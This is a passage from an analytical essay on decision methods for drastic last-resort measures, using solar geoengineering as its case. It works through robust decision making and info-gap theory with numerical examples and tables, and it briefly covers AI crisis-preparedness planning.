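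We know the planet has warmed. According to the Royal Society's summary briefing *Solar radiation modification*, the global average temperature for 2015 to 2024 was about 1.2°C above pre-industrial levels, almost entirely because of human activity. But p in our formulas, the probability of a catastrophe unless somebody prevents it, is still very uncertain.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that people increasingly present geoengineering as a possible emergency remedy. The main argument for it is speed. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so cutting emissions slows the warming but does not quickly reverse it. Particles in the stratosphere could start to cool the planet within months. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the sulphur it put there cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two.

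SRM's efficacy should be judged by the chance that it would prevent the particular disaster. That chance could be low even if SRM is nearly certain to lower the average temperature. For example, an ice sheet that has started to collapse may go on collapsing after temperatures fall, and scientists may not recognise the collapse until it is well under way.

Small tests can't show how deployment would change the climate. Researchers can release a few kilograms of material and study how the particles form, spread and react, but the effect on climate would be far too small to detect. Suppose the global average temperature varies randomly by about 0.1°C from year to year. To detect a cooling of 0.1°C with reasonable confidence, scientists would need to compare about eight years before the test with eight years during it. For a cooling of 0.01°C, they would need about 800 years on each side. Local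 rainfall varies much more than global temperature, so its response would be even harder to measure, and a test large enough to show which regions would lose rain would already be a form of deployment.

Pinatubo is a useful natural experiment, but it was a single eruption, and an SRM programme might have to continue for decades. Most of the other evidence comes from models. In May 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) published a working paper that discussed the severe limits of those models and the idealised assumptions behind the benefits they project.

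The measure would be hard to undo safely, even though the particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, because they mask warming without removing its cause. If a programme masking 1°C of warming stopped suddenly, much of that warming could return within a decade or so, which researchers call "termination shock". Warming of 1°C in ten years would be about four times as fast as today. A government could avoid this by phasing the particles out slowly, but that would take decades of stable funding and cooperation. A war or economic collapse that ended the programme during those decades would still bring rapid warming.

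Two researchers argue that "relatively simple" policies could keep the risk of termination shock low. The political theorist McKinnon replies that this depends on very optimistic assumptions about global cooperation and lasting trust, and that planning should start from the worst cases. The Royal Society's full briefing, *Solar radiation modification* (2025), stresses that any use would have to be scientifically informed, coordinated and multilateral. The European Union's ethics advisory group, the EGE (2024), warned that a country or group might act alone or even use the technology as a weapon, and that effects on temperature and rainfall would differ between regions.

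*Precaution and Solar Radiation Management* (Hartzell-Nichols, 2012) argues that any form of SRM that threatens catastrophe cannot be an appropriate precaution against the catastrophe of climate change, a conclusion much like Steel's consistency requirement. This argument is strong against a large programme, because much of the evidence that rapid warming would be disastrous is also evidence that stopping the programme suddenly would be. It is weaker against a small programme, because a sudden stop would do much less harm if the particles masked only 0.1 or 0.2°C of warming. But a programme that small could do little in an emergency. The emergency argument therefore supports large, rapid use, which is the hardest kind to justify under the precautionary principle.

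Supporters of SRM can answer that refusing it is risky too. IRGC's *A risk-risk assessment framework for Solar Radiation Modification* (2021) reports that many people think the uncertainties about stratospheric particles call for precaution, while others point out that countries may not cut emissions in time to avert catastrophic climate change. A fair comparison has to include SRM's effect on the ordinary defences, mainly emission cuts and adaptation. If governments cut emissions less because they expect particles to protect them, SRM has to make up for the lost cuts as well as its own damage.

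Much of the current argument is about research. Davies and Vinders (2025), in *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search for Climate Safety*, examined how the principle in EU law applies. They found that opponents use it to argue against research, although more research is usually a precautionary response. The opponents mainly fear the political effects of research rather than direct physical harm, which is unusual in this area of law.

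The UNEP working paper concluded that SRM is not "a viable climate response". Campaigners for the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement welcomed that finding in *Precaution Means Non-Use* (2026) and said it fitted the position of more than 600 academics. In *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, Talati (2025) wants inclusive and accountable oversight of research now that investment is growing. Erbach's (2026) briefing for the European Parliament, *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification*, describes SRM as a possible addition to emission cuts, carbon removal and adaptation. Used this way, it could start slowly and at a low level, which would make it less of a last resort.

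The case for research is stronger than the case for keeping SRM ready as an emergency measure. The economist Alan Randall, who has written a version of the precautionary principle, would accept weaker evidence for starting a remedy if the process is likely to reveal more about both the threat and the remedy. Laboratory work, modelling and very small releases can provide some of that information with little physical risk. The political risk is harder to judge, because a research programme creates experts and equipment that could make deployment more likely. A ban on research might prevent that, but a desperate government that used SRM anyway would know less about the consequences.

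## Robust decision making

Robust decision making (RDM) is mainly a way to improve the list of options, whereas the worst-case rules choose from a fixed list. Analysts test each option against many possible futures, find the conditions under which it fails, and use those findings to design a better option. RAND analysts use the method for problems such as water supply, energy and coastal protection, according to *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (RAND, 2025).

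The method grew out of an argument at RAND about computer models of war. When a British task force set sail for the Falkland Islands in April 1982, colleagues who distrusted the models challenged the modellers to predict how the conflict would go. The modellers declined, because they thought their models gave insight, not predictions. RDM builds on the same idea, that a model may show which assumptions a plan depends on even if it can't predict what will happen.

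### Load-bearing assumptions

RDM took part of its approach from assumption-based planning, which RAND developed for the US Army. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) starts with an existing plan and lists the assumptions behind it. An assumption is important if the planners would have to change the plan significantly were it false. Dewar's later book of the same name calls these assumptions "load-bearing". An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers.

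For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, planners look for three things:

- a signpost, an event or threshold that clearly shows the assumption becoming more or less safe
- shaping actions, which make the assumption less likely to fail
- hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway

For example, the earlier plan to stop a wheat disease with an untested fungicide assumes that aircraft can spread the fungicide before the spores leave the region. Spore counts at the region's edge could be the signpost. Moving the aircraft closer would be a shaping action, and storing resistant seed for replanting would be a hedging action.

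Dewar and colleagues retell an example from the oil company Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field. The plan assumed that gas would stay expensive. That depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit the Soviet Union to 35 per cent of the market, and the agreement might not survive if Soviet relations with the West improved. Shell's planners therefore identified people who might lead Soviet reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

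A good signpost is hard to misread and hard to fake. Faking is a particular worry with an intelligent opponent. If it learns which event would trigger a last resort, it may avoid causing that event, or cause it on purpose so that the government damages itself.

### The procedure

An RDM analysis has five steps:

1. List the uncertainties, the possible actions (or "levers"), the relationships that connect actions to results, and the measures of success.
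2. Use a computer model to run each option through many futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertainties.
3. Find the conditions that best separate the futures in which an option fails from those in which it succeeds. Analysts call this scenario discovery.
4. Compare the trade-offs between the options.
5. Design new options that avoid the failures, and repeat the earlier steps.

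In robust decision making (RDM), people start with the options and ask what someone would have to believe to prefer each one, whereas in a conventional analysis they first agree on the probabilities and then work out the best choice. With RDM, people who have different forecasts can sometimes agree on what to do.

David Robalino and Robert Lempert published an early application of robust decision making in 2000, and Lempert (2025) still uses it to explain the method in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*. They asked whether governments that want to cut greenhouse gas emissions should tax carbon, subsidise low-carbon technology, do both or do neither. Their model had thirty uncertain inputs and simulated producers who choose between energy technologies and learn from one another's experience. They selected 1,611 combinations of input values that all reproduced the economic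 history of 1950 to 2000 but gave emissions for the middle of this century that differed by up to a factor of ten.

Robalino and Lempert judged each policy by its regret in each future, measured in lost economic output. The tax alone and the combination consistently did better than the other two policies. The tax alone was best if climate damage was small or new technologies spread easily without help. Otherwise the combination was best. The combination was the more robust choice because it was only slightly worse than the tax alone in the futures that favored the tax, and often much better in the rest. They then had a computer search the inputs they had not yet examined for futures that would contradict this result, and it found none.

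### The example as a map of futures

In our example, the main uncertainties are the probability of the threat, p, and the efficacy of the measure, e. Suppose analysts know nothing about either and let both vary from 0 to 1, in about ten thousand evenly spaced combinations. Each "future" here is a pair of probabilities, though RDM can also use courses of events as futures.

By the threshold formula, acting has the lower expected loss if p × e is above 0.2. On a square with p along one side and e along the other, the area where this is true is

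1 − 0.2 − 0.2 × ln 5 = 0.48

where ln is the natural logarithm. Acting is better in about 48 per cent of the futures and fails, in the sense of doing worse than holding back, in the other 52 per cent.

Scenario discovery turns the region of failure into a short description. Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, gives three standards for a good one. Coverage is the share of all the failures that the description includes. Density is the share of the futures it includes that are failures. Interpretability depends on how many inputs it mentions, and fewer is better. These are some possible descriptions for the example:

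| Acting fails if | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| p is below 0.2 | 38% | 100% |
| p is below 0.4 | 65% | 85% |
| p or e is below 0.2 | 69% | 100% |
| p or e is below 0.3 | 90% | 93% |

Under the last description, which is easy to remember, one shouldn't act if the threat has less than a 30% chance of being real or the remedy has less than a 30% chance of working. It misses some failures in the middle of the square, such as when p and e are both 0.4 and their product is only 0.16.

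People can find such descriptions by looking at a graph when there are two inputs, but they need an algorithm when there are thirty. The usual algorithms produce boxes whose sides are set by limits on single inputs. In *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) found that a method that allows slanted boundaries did not outperform the two established algorithms on artificial problems with known answers. Such a method might seem better for our example, where the true boundary is a curve.

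The 48 per cent figure depends on which futures the analysts included, so it is not the probability that acting is right. With the narrower ranges from the section on precaution (p between 0.2 and 0.8, e between 0.3 and 0.8), acting is better in 68 per cent of the futures.

The share of futures in which acting is better can change even if the range of efficacy stays the same and nobody has learned anything new about the remedy. Suppose the remedy needs four steps to succeed, each with the same probability s given that the earlier ones did, so that e = s⁴. Analysts who know nothing about the steps might vary s, rather than e, evenly from 0 to 1. Efficacy still ranges from 0 to 1, but acting is now better in only 17.5 per cent of the futures.

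### Revising the options

The map shows that acting now often fails because the threat is unlikely. A staged plan could avoid those failures, such as the earlier option of spending 4 on preparation, learning whether the threat is real and using the measure only if it is. If efficacy does not fall in the meantime, the expected loss is

4 + p × [20 + 100(1 − e)]

We now count an option as failing if its expected loss is more than 10 above that of the best option for the same p and e. The second column gives the results if the measure loses half its efficacy during the delay.

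| Option | Futures in which it fails, efficacy unchanged | Futures in which it fails, efficacy halved |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 42% | 34% |
| Act now | 42% | 33% |
| Staged plan | 7% | 48% |

If efficacy is unchanged, the staged plan fails only when p is above 0.3 and e is below 0.14. In these futures the threat may well be real, but the remedy hardly works, so the government causes the damage for almost no benefit. A further revision could deal with this by testing the weakest part of the remedy during the delay and abandoning the measure if that part fails.

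If efficacy halves, the staged plan fails more often than either alternative. In about three quarters of these failures, acting at once would have been better by more than 10. The plan's load-bearing assumption is therefore that the measure will still work after the delay. Sabin and Sencer disagreed about this in 1976. A government that adopts the plan needs a signpost that the assumption is failing, such as evidence that the threat is spreading faster than expected, and a rule for cutting the investigation short when that signpost appears.

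At the best estimates of p and e, halving the efficacy raises the staged plan's expected loss from 34 to 49, compared with 40 for acting now. Staging is therefore better if the chance of halving is below 40 per cent. Officials don't have to agree on the exact chance, as long as they agree on whether it is below 40 per cent.

### Using the method for a last resort

Building a model, running it and discussing the results can take months, so most of the work has to be done before an emergency. Officials could then have ready a short description of the conditions under which each option fails, a list of signposts and a staged plan. During the emergency they would only need to judge which conditions they faced, which is still hard but easier than starting from nothing.

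RDM also fits an irreversible measure less well than it fits climate policy. Much of the robustness in RDM studies comes from adapting a policy as people learn. In Robalino and Lempert's study, the carbon tax returned to its original level in a recession, and the subsidy ended once a technology had clearly succeeded or failed. A government can't adjust an irreversible measure after using it. It can adapt only its preparations, the conditions for using the measure and its plans in case the measure fails. Protecting some of the ordinary defences from the measure's effects would be a useful hedge, because the government could still use them if the measure failed.

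Dewar and colleagues offer a test for when a planned action can wait. They ask whether there will be any warning that an assumption is failing, and whether it will come early enough for the action to take effect. If there will be no warning, they ask whether the action could still work after the assumption has failed. An action that can't wait becomes a candidate for the near future. This is good advice for preparation, because little is lost if the threat never comes. But lack of warning is not a sufficient reason to use the last resort itself, because the threat may not be real.

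A more basic difficulty is that RDM needs a model of how actions lead to results, which may be what people know least about an untested remedy. A model can leave out an important mechanism, as the Castle Bravo test showed, and running it thousands of times would not reveal the gap. Using several models built on different theories helps only if one of them contains the missing mechanism.

### Is robust satisficing a good rule?

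The developers of robust decision making often present it as an aid to thinking, not a rule for choosing. But they recommend robust satisficing to people facing deep uncertainty, which means looking for options that do well enough in a wide range of futures instead of the best option for one forecast. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines two challenges to robust satisficing.

One objection to robust decision making is that it may rely on probabilities after all. To say that an option succeeds in more futures than another, analysts have to decide how much each future counts. Counting them equally looks a lot like giving them equal probabilities, which people under deep uncertainty are supposed to lack. Counting probability estimates instead of futures may not help, because, as Savage pointed out, someone who gives a probability to each estimate can average them into a single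 estimate and use that.

In the example, if the even spread of futures over the square represented real probabilities, p and e would each average 0.5 and vary independently. The expected loss would be 45 from acting and 50 from holding back, so the government should act, even though acting is worse in 52 per cent of the futures. Counting futures favours holding back because it ignores how much better or worse acting is in each one. Acting can reduce the loss by as much as 80 but never increases it by more than 20.

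Mogensen and Thorstad suggest the reply that the estimates in the set need not be rival guesses at one correct number. If the evidence is too thin to support any single probability, the reasonable response may be to hold the whole range without treating any estimate in it as the true one. The weights on the estimates are then not probabilities of being true. They are unsure how persuasive this reply is, partly because writers on RDM often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there are correct ones. The reply is unavailable when analysts count futures in the usual sense, as most RDM studies do, because exactly one of those futures will happen, and Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to evade there.

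The other challenge is to explain why anyone should settle for a "good enough" option when they could instead choose the one that is best under the largest number of estimates. The economist Herbert Simon defended settling for good enough, or satisficing, as a way to search, because people who examine options one at a time can save effort by stopping at the first acceptable one. But this doesn't explain why they should satisfice when all the options are already in front of them.

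Mogensen and Thorstad look to voting theory for an answer, treating each probability estimate as a voter. Choosing the option that is best under the most estimates resembles an ordinary election, in which everyone votes for one candidate. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone. If the combination comes in two versions and its supporters split evenly, the tax wins an ordinary election with 40 per cent of the vote to 30 for each version. Under approval voting, supporters of the combination can vote for both versions, so each can still win 60 per cent. This matters for policy because people can divide almost any option into slightly different versions.

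The argument works only if "acceptable" means meeting a fixed standard. RDM studies often use regret, which depends on the other options. Without the staged plan on the list, holding back has a regret above 10 in 34 per cent of the futures and acting now in 33 per cent. Adding the staged plan, with efficacy unchanged, raises both figures to 42 per cent, although neither option has changed. If the standard is instead an expected loss of no more than 50, holding back fails in 50 per cent of futures and acting now in 34 per cent, whatever else is on the list. The staged plan fails in 30 per cent, a much smaller advantage than it had under regret.

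Lempert and his co-authors prefer regret because decision-makers want to avoid choices that will look foolish later. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that an unavoidable catastrophe is still a catastrophe, so a fixed standard suits catastrophic risks better. But a fixed standard gives no guidance in the worst futures, and a government considering a last resort may well be in one. If the threat is certain and efficacy is 0.3, the expected losses are 100 from holding back, 94 from the staged plan and 90 from acting now. All three fail the standard of 50, so the count treats them as equally bad.

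Mogensen and Thorstad also admit that approval voting may not be the best alternative to an ordinary election. They think the strongest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing is that other voting methods don't need a standard of acceptability.

### Uses in AI governance

Work on AI has so far used RDM's principles more than its simulations. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing harm and include little about how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. The policies contain triggers for stricter safeguards, but these are mostly internal to each company and cover one type of hazard at a time.

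Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority in charge could then look for gaps and conflicts between plans before a crisis. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions in their own plan were met. Without a penalty of this kind, a plan filed years in advance may not bind the company that filed it.

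Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, tried out part of the approach. They collected 28 scenarios in four groups: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. They chose the scenarios in each group for variety rather than likelihood. The loss-of-control scenarios, for example, differ in whether access to the AI is concentrated, whether the harm is tangible and whether the AI has improved itself. They then rated how useful government capabilities would be in each scenario. They rated 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, with at most two ratings for each.

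Under most of the five decision rules used to compare the capabilities, the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top. The order changed when only capabilities that could decisively stop a crisis were counted. Mobilising institutions then qualified in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system qualified in 32 per cent, the highest share. This matters for last resorts, which people consider when they need something decisive. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no realistic substitute, so a single gap could make the whole response fail.

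The researchers made the ratings using their own judgement, and they call the results preliminary. They also recognise that when every scenario gets equal weight, the choice of scenarios becomes a hidden weighting. An American list of 15 planning scenarios for national emergencies had the same problem. Twelve involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that officials drew from the scenarios.

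RAND has also run crisis exercises about advanced AI, which are related to RDM but distinct from it. Girven reports 52 sessions, based on nine scenarios, in which policymakers, researchers and people from industry practised responding. Such exercises can reveal options and assumptions that a model would leave out, but 52 sessions are far too few to map where a policy fails.

Neither the exercises nor the pilot establishes when a government should use a drastic measure. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately left triggers out of their method. The method identifies the capabilities a government should have, but not when to invest in capabilities it might need only in some futures.

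## Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory starts from a single best estimate, unlike robust decision making. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed it for people who have some model but no reliable probabilities and no idea how wrong it might be. An "info-gap" is the difference between what they know and what they need to know to decide responsibly.

### Robustness and opportuneness

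An info-gap analysis has three parts:

- a best estimate, surrounded by nested sets of other possible values, where each set contains everything within an error of size α
- a model that gives the outcome of each option for any of those values
- a requirement that the outcome has to meet, such as a largest acceptable loss

When α is zero, the set contains only the best estimate. The sets grow as α grows, and α has no upper limit, so nobody has to say what the worst possible error is. (This α is unrelated to the weight on the worst case in the section on precaution.)

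The robustness of an option is the largest α at which even the worst outcome in the set meets the requirement. If M is the largest acceptable loss,

robustness = the largest α for which (worst loss within α) ≤ M

Ben-Haim recommends the option with the highest robustness. A second function deals with favourable surprises. If W is a loss so low that it would count as a windfall,

opportuneness = the smallest α for which (best loss within α) ≤ W

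A low number is good here, because it means that the estimate has to be only slightly wrong for the windfall to be possible.

### The example

Suppose the government's estimates of p and e could each be wrong by up to the same fraction, α. Then p is between 0.5(1 − α) and 0.5(1 + α), and e is between 0.6(1 − α) and 0.6(1 + α), though neither can go below 0 or above 1. If α is 0.2, p could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and e anything from 0.48 to 0.72. The expected loss must not exceed M.

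If the government holds back, the worst case is the highest p, and the expected loss is

100 × 0.5(1 + α) = 50(1 + α)

If it acts, the worst case combines the highest p with the lowest e:

20 + 100 × 0.5(1 + α) × [1 − 0.6(1 − α)] = 40 + 50α + 30α²

Setting each expression equal to M and solving for α gives the robustness of each option.

| Largest acceptable expected loss (M) | Robustness of holding back | Robustness of acting |
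|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 60 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 70 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 79 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.81 |

Ben-Haim (2016) points out in *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps* that, in every such table, robustness falls as the requirement gets stricter and reaches zero when the requirement equals the predicted outcome. Here the predicted outcomes are 50 for holding back and 40 for acting. A government that acts because it expects a loss of 40 will lose more than that if its prediction contains any unfavourable error.

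The two curves cross at an α of about 0.58 and a limit of about 79. Acting is more robust below that limit, and holding back is more robust above it. Acting starts with a lead of 10, but the lead shrinks by 30α² because an overestimate of e hurts only the government that acts. At the crossing, p is about 0.79 and e is about 0.25. Their product is 0.2, the same break-even point that expected value gives.

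If the largest acceptable loss is 100, holding back has unlimited robustness because its loss can never exceed that. Acting can lead to a loss of 120, which is also why it is rejected under maximin.

Considering favourable surprises doesn't settle the choice either, because the option they favour depends on what loss would count as a windfall. If it is a loss of 30, an error of only 0.23 makes that possible when acting, compared with 0.40 when holding back. If it is a loss of 10, holding back requires an error of 0.80, and acting can never achieve it because the measure itself causes a loss of 20.

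The choice of requirement matters as much as its strictness. An expected loss of 79 is an average, and the actual loss will be 0, 20, 100 or 120. A government that mainly fears the catastrophe could instead limit its probability, which is p if the government holds back and p(1 − e) if it acts. Since p(1 − e) is never higher than p, acting is then at least as robust under every limit, and the two robustness curves no longer cross.

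### The innovation dilemma

Ben-Haim calls a choice like this an innovation dilemma. One option looks better on the best estimates but is less well understood, so it could turn out much worse than the familiar one. He resolves the dilemma by asking what outcome the decision-maker needs. If the familiar option would reliably provide that outcome, there is little reason to risk the new one.

*What Strategic Planners Need to Know in the Age of Uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2022) gives the example of farmers who need 1,171 kilograms of wheat per hectare to survive. Their traditional methods are known to produce enough in 95 per cent of years. New methods are expected to do so in 99.67 per cent, which would mean a disastrous harvest about once in 300 years instead of once in 20. But the 99.67 per cent figure depends on the rare bad years, which people know least about. Farmers who can live with 95 per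 cent should therefore keep their old methods, while the new methods are the only chance for those who need anything better.

A fuller application concerns the light brown apple moth, an Australian insect that turned up in California in 2007. Officials feared billions of dollars in crop losses and planned to spray a pheromone from aircraft to disrupt its mating. Some entomologists replied that the moth had been there for decades and was doing no harm. Ben-Haim, Osteen and Moffitt (2013), in *Policy Dilemma of Innovation*, compared doing nothing with an eradication programme, using figures typical of the dispute:

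| Policy | Programme cost | Estimated damage | Unit of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | $1.1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Eradicate | $0.09 billion | $0.55 billion | $0.55 billion |

They gave eradication a larger unit of error because it might not work and might do damage of its own. Robustness here is the number of units by which the damage could exceed the estimate without breaking the limit:

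robustness = (M − programme cost − estimated damage) / unit of error

The curves cross at about $1.4 billion. With a limit of $2 billion, doing nothing can tolerate an error of 4.5 units, and eradication only about 2.5. With a limit below $1.4 billion, eradication is more robust, but it can tolerate an error of at most about 1.3 units. As Ben-Haim and colleagues say, a policymaker who thinks errors of "a few" units are possible can't rely on either policy to meet such a strict limit.

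In December 2021 the US Department of Agriculture lifted its quarantine and said that the moth did less damage than the department had expected. In *Failure by design*, Carey, Harder and colleagues (2022) found no evidence of any economic damage. They had opposed the programme from early on, but the department's statement supports their main point. If doing nothing would have cost almost nothing, the $1.1 billion estimate was wrong by more than five units.

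So under a loose limit the analysis favoured doing nothing, which now looks right, but it did so for a bad reason. Doing nothing came out as robust because its loss, though large, seemed fairly certain. As a precaution, Ben-Haim and colleagues had left out the experts who thought the moth harmless. When they gave that view a weight of 70 per cent in a later version, the curves no longer crossed, because doing nothing then had both the lower estimated cost and the smaller error.

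People don't always classify the drastic option as the uncertain one. In his 2022 presentation, Ben-Haim also applied the idea to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as a speculative exercise and not a reconstruction of what happened. Not going to war had the lower estimated cost, but he rated it as more exposed to surprises from Iraq, with a "low" margin of safety compared with "high" for war. Going to war therefore became more robust for a policymaker prepared to accept a high cost. Advisers considering a last resort can disagree about whether the untested remedy or the threat is the great unknown, and the analysis takes that judgment as an input.

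### Sniedovich's criticism

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher at the University of Melbourne, has campaigned against the theory since 2006 and calls it "voodoo decision making". He has two main objections.

One criticism of info-gap theory is that it examines only the neighbourhood of the best estimate. Analysts move outward from the estimate until they reach the first value at which the option fails. How the option performs further away, in what Sniedovich calls "No Man's Land", has no effect on its robustness. *Fooled by local robustness* (Sniedovich, 2012) describes this as a measure of local robustness, which engineers and mathematicians have long known as the radius of stability. The radius tells them how far they can push a system from its normal state before it breaks down. That is useful if the normal state is known. Under severe uncertainty, the estimate may be little more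 than a guess, and then the truth is no more likely to be near it than anywhere else.

In our example, with a limit of 90, holding back is more robust than acting (0.80 against 0.70). But across all combinations of p and e from 0 to 1, acting meets the limit in 95 per cent of them and holding back in 90 per cent. Acting fails only in a small corner where p is high and e is low. Holding back fails whenever p is above 0.9, which is a larger area but proportionally further from the estimate.

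Sniedovich's *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* uses diagrams to illustrate that changing the estimate can also have abrupt effects. In our example, with a limit of 79 and a best estimate of 0.5 for p, both options have a robustness of 0.58. If the best estimate were 0.8, the robustness of acting would fall to 0.32 and that of holding back to zero.

His other objection is that the theory is a form of maximin, although Ben-Haim has presented it as radically different from earlier theories. The proof in *Review 2-2022* (Sniedovich, 2022) uses a game in which the decision-maker chooses an option and a size α, and an opponent then chooses the worst values of p and e within α. The decision-maker scores α if the requirement is still met and zero if it isn't. A maximin player picks the option and the α with the best guaranteed score, which is the robustness of the most robust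 option.

### The replies

Ben-Haim answered the first objection in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*. He says that every theory of robustness has to start from the analyst's models, and that starting there doesn't make the theory local. If an option's robustness is small, people should be confident only close to their estimate, but if it is large, they can be confident over a wide range. The analyst has to judge whether it is large.

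This is a fair answer when robustness is very large. Holding back under a limit of 100 is safe for every possible p, so larger errors don't matter. The answer works less well in the middle of the range. To decide whether a robustness of 0.58 is large, a government needs some idea of how wrong its estimates could be, and the theory is meant for people who don't have one. Hayes, Barry and colleagues press this point in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (2013), objecting that users bring in plausibility ad hoc when the theory's core premise rules it out (quoted in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, 2013).

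Ben-Haim replies that maximin and info-gap theory answer different questions. People using maximin ask how bad the worst case is, so they have to know how large the errors can get. Info-gap theory is for people who ask how large an error they can tolerate, and it needs a requirement instead, such as a limit on the expected loss. The two methods can also recommend different options. If the government knows that its errors could reach 0.7, the worst expected loss is 85 for holding back and about 90 for acting, so maximin favours holding back. But if the government also wants to keep the expected loss below 60, info-gap theory favours acting, because acting stays below that limit at larger errors than holding back does.

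Both men seem to be right, because they have different versions of maximin in mind. Sniedovich treats α as the payoff, while Ben-Haim compares his theory with a maximin rule that fixes the size of the error and judges options by their loss. Some users of info-gap theory accept the connection. Wintle and colleagues, quoted in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), say that it generalises maximin by finding the worst case at each of a series of levels of uncertainty. Whether the theory counts as maximin matters less than the objection about bad estimates, which would apply even if the theory were entirely new.

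Ben-Haim also argues that the more robust option is often more likely to meet the requirement, even if nobody knows the probabilities. His simplest case is a choice between a familiar option whose result is certain and a new one whose result isn't. If the familiar option meets the requirement, it is sure to succeed, and if it doesn't, the new one is at least as likely to succeed. He extends this to cases where both results are uncertain, but says it doesn't always hold. It fails in our example with a limit of 90 if all combinations of p and e are equally likely.

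Ecologists have been among the main users of the theory. Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2005), in *Robust Decision-Making under Severe Uncertainty for Conservation Management*, applied it to the Sumatran rhino. On their best estimates, captive breeding gave a population a 19.5 per cent chance of surviving for 30 years, compared with 14 per cent for a new reserve. As they allowed for larger errors in their estimates, the reserve became the better choice. Conservationists had tried captive breeding, and it had failed to increase the number of rhinos. That failure is only weak support for the theory, because Regan and colleagues already knew about it and chose their figures subjectively, as an illustration.

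One of them, Mark Burgman, later replied that Sniedovich's idea of severe uncertainty was "too narrow to be useful". Sniedovich answered in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009) that he had taken the idea from Ben-Haim, who allows the estimate to be a wild guess. Burgman's reply makes sense for ecologists who have a reasonable estimate, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the theory can cope with a very bad one.

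### How the inputs change the ranking

A government that uses the method has to choose a best estimate and decide how large the errors in p and e are relative to each other. The table shows how a few of these choices affect where the curves cross.

| Assumption | Acting is more robust if the limit is |
|---|---|
| e estimated at 0.6, with the same fractional error as p | below 79 |
| e estimated at 0.5 | below 72 |
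| e estimated at 0.4 | never |
| e at 0.6, with half the fractional error of p | below 100 |
| e at 0.6, with twice the fractional error of p | below 61 |

The last two rows use the same best estimates as the first. With a limit of 75, the government should act if it thinks e is as well known as p, and hold back if it thinks e is twice as uncertain. An estimate for an untested remedy could easily be that much more uncertain than the estimate of the threat, but it's hard to see what evidence would support "twice" over "one and a half times".

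In 2012, Chisholm and Wintle used info-gap theory to compare conserving native vegetation with planting timber on land in South Africa. According to the summary in Technion's *Environmental Regulation*, a list of info-gap studies, the preferred choice depended on the required return when they assumed that carbon and water prices were equally uncertain. When they made the carbon price much more uncertain, conservation became the more robust investment. They recommended that users include everything they know about the errors or justify treating them as equal.

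### When the method is defensible

Info-gap theory is easiest to defend when the best estimate has good evidence behind it, the relative sizes of the errors are roughly known, and the requirement comes from outside the analysis. Ben-Haim gives an engineering example that comes close to meeting these conditions. A hole drilled in a metal plate concentrates stress at its edge. An unpolished hole is meant to be a perfect circle, with a predicted stress factor of 2.0, but fine blemishes may raise that factor. Polishing removes the blemishes but leaves the hole slightly out of round, with a predicted factor of 2.9. The robustness curves for the two options cross at 3.3, so polishing is more robust if the plate can withstand a factor higher than that. The engineers know what shape they were aiming for, and drilling errors are usually small.

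A last resort rarely meets these conditions. The methods for estimating efficacy could give anything from 0.1 to 0.8, and the two ministries put the threat at 0.1 and 0.9. These figures differ from the best estimates, 0.6 for efficacy and 0.5 for the threat, by up to about 80 per cent, which is well beyond the point where the curves cross. If errors that large are credible, the lowest limit the government can rely on meeting is 90 if it holds back and 99 if it acts. Holding back gives a slightly better guarantee, but both guarantees are poor.

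The analysis can still be useful as a warning. Low robustness means that the option fails at some values close to the estimate, and this holds however little anyone knows about more distant values. If a plan to use the measure fails when efficacy is 0.55 instead of 0.6, a cabinet should know that before it acts. High robustness is less informative unless the option succeeds at nearly all the values that anyone finds credible.

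A government that uses the method should settle the limit before it sees the curves. Otherwise, people can propose whichever limit favours the choice they already prefer, a strict one for acting or a loose one for holding back. It should also repeat the analysis from each serious estimate. With the first ministry's estimate of 0.9, acting is more robust under any limit from 56, its predicted loss, up to 100. With the second ministry's 0.1, holding back is more robust under any limit. The cabinet's disagreement about the threat is therefore unresolved, and an analysis that started only from the average of 0.5 would have hidden it.

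## Where the methods agree and disagree

Several research teams have applied different decision methods to the same problem to see whether the choice of method changes the recommendation. The cautious methods gave more similar recommendations than they do in the example, partly because the problems studied were unlike decisions about a last resort.

### A lake that may turn cloudy

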